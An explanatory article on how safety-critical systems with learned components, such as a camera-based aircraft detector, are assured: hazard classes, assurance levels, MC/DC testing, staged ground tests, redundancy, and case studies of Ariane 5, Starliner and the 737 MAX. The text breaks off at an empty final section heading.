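# Staged ground testing and assurance cases for learned AI components in safety-critical systems

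## What must be shown before a safety-critical system may operate?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a car's brakes or a spacecraft's engines. Before it enters service, its maker has to show, usually to a government regulator, that it is acceptably safe. By fairly established practice, engineers work out how the system could cause harm, design it so that failures don't cause that harm, test it in stages from single parts to the whole machine, and use the results in a written argument that it is acceptably safe. They developed these methods for hardware and for software that people write line by line. Some systems now contain a learned component, meaning a model trained on data together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. It is an open question how far the older methods apply to such components.

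*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes one learned component in detail, Daedalean's camera-based detector that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. A camera on the aircraft's nose takes 12-megapixel pictures, which ordinary software cuts into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, turns each tile into a list of boxes around anything it classes as an aeroplane, a helicopter or a drone, with a confidence value for each. The tracker, also ordinary software, links the boxes from successive pictures into tracks, drops those that do not persist, and sends the rest to the cockpit display. Unlike existing collision-warning equipment, which the detector is intended to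 supplement, it does not require the other aircraft to carry a matching system. Only the network is learned. The tracker could be learned too, but conventional software makes the safety analysis easier.

### Training a model, then freezing it

Engineers collected pictures, and people labelled the aircraft in them, so that the network could learn what a helicopter looks like without a written rule. In this process, called supervised learning, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on the pictures, computes how far its output is from the labels, and adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the difference. The engineers use a second set of pictures to choose among candidate networks. They hold back a third, the test set, so that the final score comes from pictures that played no part in training or selection.

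EASA's 2024 guidance paper on machine learning covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, meaning that they don't keep learning in service. A frozen network is a fixed calculation, so the same picture always produces the same boxes. But the aircraft's computer is different from the one used for training, and engineers often have to compress the network to make it run fast enough in flight. Cima and colleagues treat the move to the aircraft's computer as a risk in its own right, because the network has to keep the performance that engineers measured beforehand.

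A high test score matters only if it predicts how the system will perform in the air. Generalisation is how well a trained model performs on inputs that were not in its training data. Theory guarantees only that the average error on new inputs stays below the error measured in development plus a margin, which shrinks as the data set grows. A good average can hide poor performance on some inputs, such as pictures of dark helicopters against dark ground. Robustness is a separate property, defined as how well the model keeps its performance when something disturbs its inputs, such as sun glare or a dirty lens.

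The guarantee also assumes that the new pictures come from the same mix of conditions as the old ones. Engineers call a change in that mix distribution shift. For example, if a network learned from pictures of summer fields and then flew over snow, its test score would be weak evidence of how well it works there.

For this reason, the developers have to write down in advance the conditions in which the component must work, called its operational design domain. The detector has to work in daylight, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, in weather clear enough to fly by sight, and at least 300 feet above the ground. EASA uses the term only for the learned component and wants more detail than an aircraft's own operating limits provide. The extra detail matters because an aircraft's limits concern things like altitude and temperature, while the network's inputs vary in brightness,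 contrast and the apparent size of the target. In one of the pictures that Cima and colleagues print, a helicopter fills a single pixel. EASA makes the definition central but gives no further guidance on how to write one, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center.

### Hazards, severity and tolerated failure rates

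A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For the detector, the obvious hazard is a display that shows clear sky while another aircraft approaches. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. A failure is an event after which a part no longer works as intended, whether it stops working or gives wrong output. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) explains that a fault, the underlying cause of a failure, can exist long before the failure occurs. Cima and colleagues mention a network that consistently misidentified traffic cones as helicopters. That fault was present from the end of training, but it produces a failure only when a cone comes into view and the pilot receives a false warning.

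Civil aviation limits how often a failure may occur according to how severe its effects are. The unit of analysis in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aeroplanes, is the "failure condition", meaning the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it, given the phase of flight and the surroundings. The detector examples below come from Cima and colleagues.

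| Severity class | Effect | Tolerated average rate per flight hour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | Loss of passenger entertainment |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | The detector stops and the crew gets a warning |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | The detector stops silently with no traffic near |
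| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | The detector stops silently with traffic threatening |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | An aircraft with no pilot acts on a false detection near the ground |

A failure is much less serious when the crew knows about it, because a warned pilot looks out of the window. How the detector is used matters as much as whether the crew is warned. Cima and colleagues also consider a version in which the detector feeds a fully autonomous flight computer. Losing detection without warning then becomes catastrophic rather than hazardous when traffic is threatening. In an empty sky it becomes hazardous rather than major, since a single outside event, another aircraft on a collision course, would be enough to cause disaster. The camera and the network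 could be identical in both versions, so assessors need to know what a network is for before they can judge how dangerous its mistakes are.

The figure of 10⁻⁹, one in a billion, comes from rough arithmetic that British regulators did for Concorde. By the FAA's account, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems. Systems on the new aircraft should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. It was impractical to prove this by adding up every hazard, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

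To get a feel for the number, take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. Together they log 90 million hours. A failure condition that sits exactly at the limit would have about a 9 percent chance of ever occurring in that fleet, which is far too rare for ordinary testing to measure directly. Nor does the FAA let the number stand alone. A calculation of 10⁻⁹ does not suffice if experience indicates that the condition can happen, and no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. By that second rule, an autonomous aircraft could not stake everything on one detector. (Daedalean aims its product at light aircraft, helicopters and electric vertical take-off aircraft, which have rules of their own with the same class names.)

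### Why software gets a level instead of a rate

These rates apply to the failure conditions of a system. Engineers calculate them from the failure rates of its parts. Hardware such as a pump or a circuit board wears out or breaks at random, and years of service show how often. Software, which does not wear out, fails because of design faults that are in every copy from the start and stay hidden until an input triggers them.

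Engineers can test every case for a simple system, but the FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for a complex one because it can be in too many different states. For complex systems, the FAA relies on development assurance, the planned work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected their mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The amount of work depends on how bad a failure would be. Civil aviation uses assurance levels that run from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E for no safety effect. Higher levels require more analysis, testing and independent checking.

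Level A therefore describes how people built the software, not how often it fails, and critics have long pointed out this gap. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) grants that a better process can lead to better software but finds the link too weak to count as evidence of dependability. It adds that even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software. The best reply is the service record. The FAA has kept its figures since Concorde because aircraft designed this way, with fail-safe design as well as calculation, have proved acceptably safe. That is a fair reply for conventional software, but it provides no evidence that trained networks are safe, because the record contains hardly any of them.

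EASA thinks existing methods do not fit a data-driven learning process, so it proposes adding learning assurance, the planned activities that show that developers have found and corrected errors in that process. The finished component must also generalise well enough and be robust enough for its job. An assurance level still applies, and the system around the network still needs ordinary development assurance.

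### From hazards to requirements, and back up

The safety analysis has to begin with the whole aircraft, because a part can work as designed and still be dangerous where it is installed. Engineers list the system's functions, which for the detector are detecting other aircraft, tracking them, monitoring its own health, exchanging data with the rest of the aircraft it is installed on, and predicting collisions. Then they ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. Aviation engineers call this a functional hazard assessment, and each serious consequence it identifies leads to one or more safety requirements.

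A single hazard can create requirements for hardware, software and the pilot. Close to the runway, traffic on the ground can set off false warnings just when the crew is busiest, a hazard that Cima and colleagues class as major. The detector must therefore issue no warnings below 300 feet. The aircraft's instruments must supply a correct height, the detector's software must compare it with the limit and block the output, and the display must show the pilot that the detector is off. The pilot must keep looking outside while it is off.

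Engineers draw the process as a V. Requirements pass down the left side from the aircraft to its systems, and then to each system's hardware and software items, which are built at the bottom. Engineers work up the right side, checking each item, then the assembled system, then the aircraft against the requirements at the same level on the left. Different standards govern different levels. For PilotEye, a traffic detector that Daedalean is developing with the avionics maker Avidyne, Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* lists ARP 4754 and ARP 4761 for the system, DO-254 for hardware and DO-178C for software. The network fits poorly at the bottom of the V because nobody can break "detect aircraft" down into steps for a programmer to code. The training data therefore has to serve partly in place of detailed requirements, and a gap in the data can do the same damage as a missing requirement.

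Two kinds of checking go on along the V. Verification asks whether the product meets its stated requirements. Validation asks whether those requirements, and the product that came out of them, suit the real use. A product can pass verification and still fail validation. The National Research Council gives the example of the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was dependable there. Engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where the old assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically. (Machine-learning engineers also call the pictures they use to choose among candidate networks a "validation set", which is a different thing.)

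Human behaviour is the hardest part to check. The FAA asks the applicant to verify that a warning appears when it should, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. It does not ask for a probability of human error, which it considers infeasible to provide at present, and relies instead on the judgement of pilots and human-factors specialists. The National Research Council disagrees. It holds that if a system is safe only when people act in a certain way, the evidence should include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. Cima and colleagues, for example, class silent loss of the detector as major or hazardous on the assumption that pilots will watch for traffic as carefully with the detector as without it. But pilots do come to rely on such aids, and the National Research Council warns of this with moving-map displays. If pilots stop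 looking, the severity classes are too low and the requirements based on them are too weak.

The results of all this work go into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Many laws and companies use the term "safety case", while the National Research Council uses "dependability case". The Council wants the case to be clear enough that reviewing it costs at most a tenth as much as writing it.

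## How is a conventional system tested in stages on the ground?

Engineers work up the right side of the V in stages, from testing a few lines of code to testing the complete machine doing its real job. As Lions explains in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the aim at each level is to check what engineers could not check at the level before. Small tests are quick and make the faulty part easy to identify. Large tests are more realistic, but they tie up scarce equipment, and the faults they reveal can be hard to trace. They can still be worth the expense, since NASA estimates that correcting a fault after delivery costs 10 to 100 times as much as correcting it during testing.

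### Testing the code

A unit test runs one small piece of a program on inputs for which the tester knows the correct output. For the traffic detector, one such piece is the function that blocks warnings below 300 feet. A unit test takes a fraction of a second, so developers can rerun thousands of them after every change, and most of the effort goes into writing them.

A function that blocks a warning at 299 feet and allows one at 301 can pass its unit tests even if another part of the program supplies the height in metres. Engineers need software integration tests to find that error. In these tests, they join the pieces and check the data that pass between them, the order in which they run, and the memory and processor time they share. Each piece should pass its own tests first, because otherwise a wrong answer from the assembled program could come from anywhere in it.

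Engineers measure structural coverage to judge whether they have tested the code enough. Structural coverage is how much of the program's code or logic the tests have exercised. The simplest version counts the statements that ran at least once. For the most critical airliner software, regulators demand a much stricter version called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *Testing* (Gurfinkel, 2020) defines a decision as a logical expression in a program and conditions as the basic true-or-false parts that make it up. According to *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994), MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition independently and correctly affects the outcome of its decision.

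Suppose that a warning must sound when another aircraft is close (A) or closing fast (B), and the pilot's own aircraft is above 300 feet (C). The rule is "(A or B) and C". Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* uses a rule of the same form to show how little the weaker measures demand. One test with all three conditions true and one with all three false are enough to give every condition, and the decision itself, both values. But a programmer who had mistakenly written "A and B and C", or just "C", would pass both tests. MC/DC needs at least four:

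| Test | A: close | B: closing fast | C: above 300 feet | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | Warning |
| 2 | False | True | True | Warning |
| 3 | False | False | True | No warning |
| 4 | True | False | False | No warning |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in A and give different results, so A affects the result on its own. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 show it for C. The mistaken "A and B and C" now fails test 1, and "C" alone fails test 3.

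The minimum number of tests for MC/DC is one more than the number of conditions, as the testing-tool maker LDRA explains, while the number of possible combinations doubles with every condition added. A decision with six conditions therefore needs at least 7 tests for MC/DC and 64 for every combination. However, the smaller set of tests can miss errors. If the programmer had written "exactly one of A and B, and C", the code would pass all four tests with full coverage, yet the pilot would get no warning of an aircraft that was both close and closing fast. Measuring coverage also won't reveal a condition that everyone forgot, because there is no code for that condition.

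Even so, a gap in coverage is useful evidence. Engineers write their tests from the requirements, so if some code never runs, either a test is missing or the code serves no stated requirement. NASA requires 100 percent MC/DC for the safety-critical components of its own software and requires a reasoned waiver for anything less. Where tests cannot reach the required figure, NASA accepts inspection or analysis of the remaining code. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers of aviation software called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

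### Joining the code to the machine

Once the program runs as a whole, engineers connect it to a simulated vehicle. The simulation supplies sensor readings, the real code responds with commands, and the simulation calculates how the vehicle would move and what its sensors would read next. This closed loop exposes errors that build up over time, such as a steering correction that makes each swing larger than the last. It also lets engineers test the code against storms and engine failures that would be too dangerous to try with a real vehicle. The main expense is building the models and checking them against measurements, which engineers must do before they rely on the results.

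Until this stage, the code may have run on an ordinary desktop machine. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real computer runs the final code while its cables carry signals from simulated surroundings. Engineers can then check whether the processor keeps up, messages arrive on time and the electrical connections work. The test runs in real time, so a ten-hour flight takes ten hours, and a programme may have only a few sets of the equipment. The computer and software should be the versions that will fly, or the engineers should know exactly how they differ.

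Aircraft makers go further with a rig called an "iron bird", a frame that holds the aircraft's real hydraulic, electrical and flight-control equipment, laid out much as in the aircraft. Machinery pushes back on the controls as air would. The rig can reveal problems that don't appear when units are tested separately, such as a loss of hydraulic pressure when several controls move at once. It needs a building, a nearly complete set of parts and a permanent crew, so each unit should pass its own tests before it is installed.

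Spacecraft engineers do the equivalent by testing the assembled vehicle. Before the launch of the International Space Station's US laboratory module, they powered up the whole module and ran its main computers under the load they expected in orbit, and the computers crashed. *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, a NASA paper by Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, traces the crash to inaccurate simulated data traffic in the software laboratory. The team reworked and retested the software before launch.

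Engineers also use these rigs for fault injection. They deliberately cut a signal, corrupt a message or stop a processor, then check that the rest of the system detects the fault and recovers. The number of injections they need depends on how reliable the recovery has to be. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) gives the example of a pair of computers that must fail in at most two of every million ten-hour missions. To meet that requirement, the pair must recover from more than 99.95 percent of single faults. Estimating that share accurately enough takes about 20,000 injections, or 14 days at one injection a minute.

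For a five-computer system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion, the share must exceed 99.99982 percent. Demonstrating this takes over a million injections, or almost 1.9 years of testing without a break. Johnson and Butler consider even this estimate optimistic, because a fault can lie dormant for longer than a minute. They would rather keep the design simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that no single fault can make it fail.

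### Shaking, heating and running the whole vehicle

Laboratory conditions are mild, so engineers also run environmental tests. They shake the equipment, blast it with noise, heat and chill it, expose it to radio interference and, for spacecraft, put it in a vacuum. They test single units first and then, where a chamber is large enough, the whole vehicle. Gill and colleagues describe two kinds of test. Qualification tests expose a design to conditions harsher than the worst that engineers expect, to show that it has a margin. Acceptance tests expose each unit that will fly to the worst expected conditions, to catch poor workmanship. Both take time and money and use up some of the hardware's life.

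Engineers have to know what conditions to expect, and NASA's guiding rule is that no equipment should be exposed to an environment for the first time in flight. NASA broke this rule when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The coldest earlier shuttle launch had been at 53 °F, but on the morning of the accident crews measured 25 °F on one solid rocket booster and 8 °F on the other. Tests of the boosters' motors had not covered temperatures that low.

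In a ground run, the vehicle operates under its own power while on the ground. Aircraft run their engines and then taxi, and rockets fire while clamped down. Heat, vibration, fuel flow, electronics and software now actually interact. Before the first shuttle flight, engineers conducted 18 test-stand firings of three main engines with a flight-like fuel tank. Gill and colleagues count at least four significant failures that these firings uncovered, several of which could have destroyed the vehicle, even though the same campaign also included 575 single-engine firings. An accident at this stage can wreck a vehicle and its test stand, so the team should fix or formally accept every known problem beforehand.

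The system then enters limited operation. Test pilots first fly a new aircraft without passengers, in good weather and within a small part of its speed and altitude range. They widen that range as results match predictions. A new spacecraft may first fly without a crew. Only this stage tests the system in its real environment, but flights are expensive and provide few test hours, and a serious fault can destroy the vehicle.

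### "Test like you fly"

A vehicle can pass every one of these stages and still fail at its job, because each test differs from real operation in some way. *The Test Like You Fly Process Guide* (White and Tilney, 2016), written for the US Air Force's space programmes, turns the space engineers' maxim "test like you fly" into a procedure. It focuses on the gap between verification and validation because a number of spacecraft met every requirement on the ground and then failed early in flight.

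Even an impressive environmental test can be quite unlike a flight. White and Tilney note that a noise test lasts 60 seconds, while an ascent can last up to 60 minutes. A vacuum chamber may take eight hours to pump down, but the pressure falls within minutes during a launch. Engineers usually check a spacecraft's subsystems in the chamber one at a time, although they all run together in orbit. The worst practice White and Tilney describe is running test scripts in alphabetical order.

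Their remedy is to run the complete system, including its ground station and real procedures, through the mission's events in the right order and at the right speed. They collected the results of 50 such end-to-end tests on 23 spacecraft, some lasting weeks. On average, a test found between three and four flaws serious enough to curtail the primary mission, although engineers had already finished checking the requirements. This is strong evidence that checking a system against its requirements misses serious flaws, but it doesn't show how many the end-to-end tests also missed.

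Nobody can follow the maxim completely. Engineers generally can't dock two finished spacecraft in Earth's gravity, for example. Gill and colleagues therefore want each programme to list every difference between test and flight, judge what faults each one could hide, and have managers accept the remaining risk while there is still time to add a test.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The Ariane 5 rocket, which used the reused guidance software mentioned in Section 1, broke apart on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after engine ignition began. Lions, who chaired the official inquiry, explains the failure in detail.

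Two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software measured the rocket's movements, one active and the other running as a backup. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, including a function that aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that crews could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. It served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers kept it to keep the software in common with Ariane 4.

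The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large to convert. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup shut down first, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

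Engineers had added the backup on the assumption that hardware breaks at random, one unit at a time. But both units ran identical software, so they had the same fault. This was a common-cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail for one shared reason.

Unit tests would probably not have helped. The engineers already knew that such conversions could fail. They had found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large margin. Full structural coverage would not have exposed the mistake either, since the line of code worked for every value up to its limit. The tests lacked the new trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

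Simulation with the real code would have caught the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure. The supplier could also have run a hardware-in-the-loop test on a single unit, mounting it on a turntable and feeding it artificial acceleration signals for the predicted flight. Lions concludes that this test would have exposed the fault.

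The project had another good opportunity in its full-system simulation facility, where engineers flew many simulated missions with real equipment. They had planned to include the real inertial units but decided in 1992 to use software models instead. They argued that the units had passed their own qualification, that the test signals weren't precise enough, and that only a model could imitate some failures. Lions accepts these points as technically valid but still judges the decision a risk, because a system test is meant to check the whole system for its particular use. A simulator can reasonably replace a real part only if earlier tests have fully covered that part, and here they had not.

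### Starliner's 2019 test flight

Boeing's Starliner capsule, built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first orbital flight, uncrewed, on 20 December 2019. It missed an engine firing soon after leaving its rocket, used too much fuel recovering, and landed two days later without docking with the station as planned.

A joint NASA and Boeing review team investigated two software errors and a communications fault. According to NASA, Starliner had copied the time from its Atlas V rocket before the final part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time. This left the capsule's clock wrong by 11 hours, SpaceNews reported, so its software treated the engine firing as long past.

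Boeing and the rocket's maker, United Launch Alliance, tested their software together but stopped each simulation when the capsule separated from the rocket. The engine firing was due about half an hour after lift-off. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* quotes John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, as saying that a run "a number of minutes longer" would have exposed the error. A single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and Boeing's engineers thought it more logical to divide the mission into pieces. Mulholland denied that they were taking shortcuts. The engineers may well have tested each piece thoroughly, but the clock was set in one piece and caused trouble only in the next.

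Engineers found the second error during the flight, while searching the software for other problems. Starliner jettisons its service module, which carries thrusters, before the crew module re-enters the atmosphere. The thruster controller needed one map of thrusters and valves for the joined spacecraft and another for the service module alone, but the interface documents listed only the first. With the wrong map, the service module could have hit the crew module and damaged its heat shield. Controllers sent up a correction about three hours before landing.

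A hardware-in-the-loop test with the real controller would have caught this. When Boeing ran the qualification test, the controller was in New Mexico for thruster firings, and the emulator that replaced it did not have the correct map. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory, where engineers reran the sequence and found the problem.

The communications fault, by contrast, came from radio interference that repeatedly disrupted the link to the ground. Spaceflight Now reports that 36 of the 37 interruptions occurred over northern Europe and Russia. Engineers could have reproduced them in a laboratory only if they had thought to simulate that interference, so they did not find the fault until limited first operation.

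The review produced 80 recommendations. According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), 21 of them concerned testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight. Boeing set aside $410 million to repeat the mission, according to IPS News (2020), which gives some idea of what the missing day of testing cost. Before the second uncrewed flight in 2022, engineers rehearsed the mission in the software laboratory for over 100 hours, according to Ex Terra's *Software Milestone Achieved by Starliner Team*.

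Those rehearsals could not show whether the hardware suited its environment. Starliner's thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights and again in 2024 as the spacecraft approached the station with two astronauts. The Space Review, drawing on NASA's later investigation, reports that tests before the 2019 flight had indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk and went ahead with the flight.

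### More combinations than anyone can test

A single extra test would have caught each of these software errors, but engineers have to choose their tests in advance from an enormous number of possibilities. A program with 100 independent on-off settings has about 10³⁰ combinations, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 40 trillion years. Real software also depends on the order and timing of events and on numbers that can take a vast range of values.

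Dividing the system into parts makes each part easier to test, but it moves some of the difficulty to the connections between them. According to White and Tilney, space systems are so complex that engineers can almost never specify an interface for every combination of conditions that matters. Backups add more connections, as in Johnson and Butler's example of an experimental F-16 fighter with three computer channels. Its developers let the channels run without a common clock because they feared that lightning or electromagnetic interference could disable synchronised channels together, but this greatly complicated the design. Most of the anomalies in flight tests came from oversights in joining separately developed systems, and many came directly from unexpected interactions between the unsynchronised channels and the software that managed the backups.

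Staged testing can therefore find faults but can't show that none remain. In one case that White and Tilney describe, the US Air Force ran a 72-hour demonstration of a spacecraft's mission after the flight software had passed all its earlier tests. Software defects caused the mission to abort in the 68th hour. A 60-hour demonstration would have ended before that failure, and the spacecraft would have gone into orbit with the same defects.

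## How can a system stay safe when one component fails?

Testing cannot find every fault, so engineers also design systems assuming that some component will fail in service. The basic technique is redundancy, which means giving the same job to two or more components, called channels. Aircraft makers rely on redundancy to meet the rule from Section 1 that no single failure may lead to catastrophe.

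The right response to a failure depends on whether the system can safely stop. A fail-safe system moves to a harmless state. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives the example of a Swedish railway where two different programs control the signals, which turn red if the programs disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs also control the slats and flaps, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. If their outputs differ too much, the system disconnects after a set delay, and the crew can still land using backup procedures.

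A fail-operational system must keep working after a failure. An airliner whose computers move its control surfaces needs this because it can't stop in mid-air. Two channels are not enough if the system can only detect that their outputs differ, because it can't tell which one is correct. With three channels, the system can use the majority's output, but this requires extra hardware and a voter that must itself be reliable.

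### What shared failures do to the arithmetic

Suppose a protection system has two channels, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, meaning that one channel's failure makes the other's no more likely, both fail together once in 10,000 × 10,000 demands, a probability of 10⁻⁸.

Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels at once. Those shared failures alone happen once in a million demands, so the pair fails about 100 times as often as we would expect from multiplying the two channels' failure rates.

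| Channels, any one of which is enough | All failures independent | 1% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Two | 10⁻⁸ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three | 10⁻¹² | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ |

The third channel adds almost no protection, because the shared cause disables it too. To get the chance of failure below one in a million, engineers would have to find and remove shared causes.

Voting has the same weakness. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three versions of a program that run once a second, each wrong once in a million runs. The vote fails when at least two versions are wrong together. If they fail independently, the probability of this is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. Testing can't show that the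 voted system fails less than once in a billion hours, because each pair of versions would have to fail together less often than that, which is far too rare to measure (see Section 4).

For physical breakdowns, Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption if the channels have separate housings and power supplies and good shielding. The assumption fails for design faults in identical channels, as Ariane 5's identical backup showed. In nuclear power, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, software faults shared by identical copies are the main common-cause concern, and the established defence is to use different designs. For software, this can mean N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification and the system votes on the outputs.

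### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. They got 15 sample inputs with correct answers for debugging, and each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each program was given a different set of tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

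Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

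About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Students at both universities made these shared mistakes, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people make mistakes in the same places.

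Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected strongly. They argued that the experiment measured a casual classroom process without proper development standards, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also claimed that their own six-version experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results.

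About five years after the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that the students had tested their programs themselves before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs' average failure rate of 0.0007 was far lower than any the UCLA group had published. The UCLA experiment had counted identical faults and had not tested independence. A vote fails when versions go wrong on the same input, even if their faults are different. The UCLA experiment's 64-page specification also dictated algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 versions, whose team included one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion about independence as Knight and Leveson.

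The reply convincingly defends Knight and Leveson's narrow claim that failures were not independent in the problem they tested. Their critics had no data to the contrary. Knight and Leveson conceded that all these experiments used students and small programs, so nobody knows how large the effect is in a real aircraft.

In the same experiment, voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly one in a million. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, therefore recommend diverse software for high reliability and point to good service records in flight control and railway signalling. But they say an assessor can't calculate how much reliability a particular set of versions has gained from diversity.

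The question is topical again because, as *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) on the software engineering blog Shape of Code points out, language models make extra versions cheap to produce. Ten programs from one model would need the same test as the students' programs, because the model could easily misread the specification the same way each time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Redundant parts help only if the system uses them. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. When the aircraft was first delivered, a flight-control function called MCAS acted on the reading of only one. MCAS was conventional software, not a learned component. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines made the control column feel too light at high angles of attack. To compensate, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal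 stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the two crashes that followed. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensors differed by 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

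Besides relying on a single sensor, MCAS reset itself whenever the pilots corrected the stabiliser and released the switch, then acted again five seconds later, according to the FAA's post-accident review (2020). Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, however far it had already gone. Repeated commands could therefore put the aircraft so far out of balance that the crew could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

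Boeing had classed unintended MCAS operation as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond quickly. Its engineers tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. They did not simulate a failed sensor, which in the real flights also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. Three crews met the fault in service, and the NTSB found that they responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

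The revised software compares the readings from both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This makes MCAS fail-safe, because pilots can fly without it. The software also permits only one activation each time the angle rises, and stops the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control to recover. Both limits reduce the damage if a wrong reading goes undetected.

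With two sensors, the computers can detect a disagreement but can't determine which reading is wrong. Boeing has since developed software that calculates an additional angle from other flight data and uses it to reject a false reading, according to the Dutch aviation site Up in the Sky's *'Nieuwe' Boeing 737 MAX voltooit laatste test* (2026). The calculated angle acts as a third, dissimilar channel. The FAA has certified the 737 MAX 10 with the system, and AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that existing MAX aircraft must have the update by October 2029.

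### Supervising a learned controller

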